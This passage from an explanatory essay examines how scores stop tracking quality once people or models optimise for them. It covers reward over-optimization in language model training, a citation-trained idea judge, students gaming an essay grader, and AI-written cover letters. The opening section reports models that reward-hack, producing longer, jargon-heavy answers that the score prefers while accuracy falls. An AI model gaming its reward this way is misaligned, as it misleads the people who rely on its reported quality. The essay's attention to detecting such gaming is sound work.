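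When training goes on long enough, quality can fall while the score is still rising. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises a 2023 study in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton found this both in training and when a program only picked the highest-scoring of many answers. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model learned to answer medical questions from a checklist-based score. An independent score rose with the training score at first, peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while the training score climbed to 72%. The decline was much larger for the legal model in *Better Call Reward* (2026). After training, 141 of its 320 test answers had gone from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. The answers had also become 86 words longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

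### An idea generator trained on predicted citations

Tong and colleagues used a four-billion-parameter version of their citation judge to train two language models to propose research ideas. Each model reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and writes several ideas for follow-up studies, each with a title and abstract. The judge compares every pair of ideas, and an idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. With eight ideas, for example, one that won five of its seven comparisons would get a reward of .71.

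Each trained model and its untrained version proposed ideas for the same 200 papers, and three large language models voted on which idea had more potential impact. The trained 30-billion-parameter model won 81.5% of the time, and the trained four-billion-parameter model won 76.5%. On papers published after the training period, the win rates were 83.0% and 76.0%, respectively.

Most of this gain doesn't depend on citations. When a judge without any citation training supplied the rewards, the larger model still beat its untrained version 73.0% of the time. Citation training added 8.5 points, and 12.5 points on the later papers. With 200 papers in each test, those gaps are about two and three standard errors, so the judge probably learned something from citations that also predicts the voting models' preferences.

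The test doesn't show whether the ideas are good. Nobody has carried them out, as Tong and colleagues acknowledge, and the test uses no later outcomes. The voters are language models, like the judge that gave the rewards, and may share its bias toward fashionable topics or an impressive style. The judge was also trained on real abstracts, whose results researchers had to obtain, whereas the idea generator can describe any result without obtaining it. The judge picked the more cited of two real papers in 77.3% of test pairs, but that accuracy may not hold for abstracts written to win its comparisons.

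The trained model also won 54.2% of comparisons with three leading language models, up from 30.3% before training. The same three models voted on the winners, so each helped judge its own ideas. A better test would have researchers carry out ideas from the model before and after training, without knowing which version produced them. A much easier first step would be to count the words in each version's ideas.

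### Pupils and scientists who adapt

People also change how they write in response to scores. *Essay Grading Goes Digital* (Manzo, 2017; first published in 2003) describes seventh-graders in California who used Criterion, a grading program from the Educational Testing Service. They soon found that certain predictable words and phrases earned good grades whatever the quality of the essay, and they called using them "schmoozing". It did little harm, because the program was for practice and their teacher still read some of the work herself. This is one classroom's story, but it shows that writers can exploit a model while knowing little about it.

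A writer can also weaken a score without knowing it exists. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which cover most of the sciences. To detect help from a language model, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared word frequencies in the originals and the rewrites. They measured writing complexity by sentence and word length. Their label for quality was whether a preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

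On arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, more complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of language model use, but a lower chance among papers with them, even though the latter were more complex on average. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to the 2024 ICLR conference showed the same reversal. Authors who started using language models also posted 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN than similar authors who didn't, so the share of papers in which complexity is misleading was probably growing.

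The study acknowledges that its results don't prove language models caused the reversal. Weaker researchers may have been quicker to use them. The detector also misses heavily edited output, so the papers it catches may come from less careful users. Whatever the cause, a model trained on papers from before 2023 would give complex writing higher scores and overrate many newer papers. In Kousha and Thelwall's study, ChatGPT's scores for research rose with sentence length.

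### Cover letters before and after AI

Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs, provides more detailed evidence because it records both the letters and how employers responded. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) analysed 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs between 2021 and 2024. A language model graded applications from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely they addressed the particular job.

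Before ChatGPT, employers valued tailored letters highly. A letter one standard deviation better raised a worker's chance of getting the job as much as lowering their bid by $25.67. Such letters took effort to write, and among workers who got the job, those who had put in more effort were more likely to complete it successfully. The effort required made the letters informative, which economists call signalling.

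In 2024 the same improvement was worth only $14.85. The value per point on the scale fell more steeply, from about $9 to about $3, because letters varied more. The grades no longer predicted whether the worker would finish the job successfully. Among applicants who used the site's own AI tool, those who spent longer had slightly less tailored letters, a reversal of the earlier pattern.

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) looked more closely at the April 2023 launch of that tool, using 5.8 million bids from that year. Only workers on certain paid plans could use it, so the researchers could compare the change in their letters with the change in everyone else's. Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations. After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52%. It fell even for letters written without the tool,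 because employers couldn't tell which letters had been written with it. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, which are harder to fake but which newcomers don't have, and the correlation between reputation and replies rose by 22%.

Both studies found, using different measures, that tailored letters lost value, so that result is well established. The effect on who gets hired is still uncertain. Using a simulation, Galdin and Silbert estimate that without informative letters, employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring or wages. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the total number of jobs filled can stay the same while different people fill them.

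Galdin and Silbert chose not to build their measure of letters by training a model on successful applications, because what makes an application succeed depends on how other applicants are writing at the time. The same problem affects any model that predicts hiring from text.

### Decisions about people

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan argue against the common practice of predicting what individuals will do and treating them accordingly. They describe problems that recur across such systems. The label often differs from what the institution cares about, the people being judged differ from those in the training data, and many life outcomes are hard to predict. People may also change their behaviour to suit the model, and those it misjudges have little chance to contest the result. Because these faults are so common, Wang and colleagues want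 anyone who deploys such a system to justify it. Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, likewise propose that institutions ask whether the predictive task is legitimate before they build anything.

Another of their objections is that even an accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision, because knowing who is at risk is different from knowing whom help would benefit. Suppose a college can give tutors to 100 students, and a model perfectly predicts each student's chance of dropping out. The 100 students most likely to drop out may not be the 100 whom a tutor would help most.

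| Students | Drop out without a tutor | Drop out with a tutor | Dropouts prevented per 100 tutors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk | 80% | 78% | 2 |
| Middle risk | 40% | 25% | 15 |

If the students the model ranks higher are leaving for lack of money, tutoring won't help them much. The college would do better to tutor the students ranked lower, but it can only find this out by trying tutoring with both groups.

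The usual defence of using such scores is that somebody has to decide, and human judges also make errors and rely on proxies. Page's figures imply that two teachers' ratings of an essay's creativity correlated at only about .24. Employers who read cover letters also relied on a proxy. In a 2006 meta-analysis covering 56 years of research, Ægisdóttir and colleagues found statistical predictions somewhat more accurate on average than those of mental health practitioners. A formula is also easier to examine. Obermeyer and colleagues could detect the bias in a health care algorithm because they had its scores for every patient, whereas a doctor's private rule of thumb leaves no such record.

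This reply answers anyone who compares a model with a perfect judge, but it doesn't show that the model's decisions are better than people's, because the studies of accuracy compare predictions. Human errors also have the advantage of differing from person to person. An applicant whom one employer underrates can try another, but if every employer uses the same model, they will all make the same mistake. People can also notice when a proxy stops working. Employers on Freelancer.com gave less weight to tailored letters within a month of the tool's launch, while a fixed model would have kept rewarding them.

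Evidence can settle part of the dispute. An institution could randomly assign cases to its present procedure or to one that uses the model, then compare what happens to the people in each group. Where the predictions are weak, it should include a simple rule or a lottery as a third option, since a lottery costs little to run and nobody can game it.

### Checking a model in use

A model in use should be tested on new outcomes, including some from cases where its score played no part. Suppose a forum puts the posts with the highest predicted votes at the top of the page. Those posts get more readers and so more votes, and the model will seem accurate even if its predictions are poor. If the forum also positions a small random share of posts without regard to the score, the developer can test the model on votes it has not influenced.

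The developer should turn the fresh outcomes into new conflict pairs and compare the model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on the old ones. The comparison needs enough pairs to distinguish a real drop from chance. A fall from 70% to 60% is about three standard errors with 400 pairs in each set, which is unlikely to be chance, but only about one with 50 in each, which could easily be.

Outcomes can take years to observe, but a developer can see changes in the texts immediately. On Freelancer.com, the average grade for cover letters rose from 5.2 to 7.5 while the average time spent on an application fell from 1.5 minutes to 1.1. When a proxy feature becomes more common and takes less effort to produce, the developer has reason to distrust it before any outcomes are known.

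If the score is used to train another model, developers should check the texts that model now writes, and check them for several features at once, as Lamparth and colleagues recommend. People should also judge a sample at regular intervals, so that training can stop when their ratings stop rising. In the medical example, ratings stopped rising around step 240, and the remaining 360 steps did harm. Retraining the reward model on new human judgements slows the decline, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that each round helps less than the one before.

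Retraining makes sense when the text still contains information about quality but the model's weights are out of date. A hiring model retrained on letters from 2024, for example, would give less weight to tailoring. The developer should retire the model if, after retraining, it still can't beat a length-only baseline on new texts or does no better than chance when comparing texts of equal length. The developer should then look for evidence that is harder to fake, such as an essay written under supervision or a short paid trial of the work.
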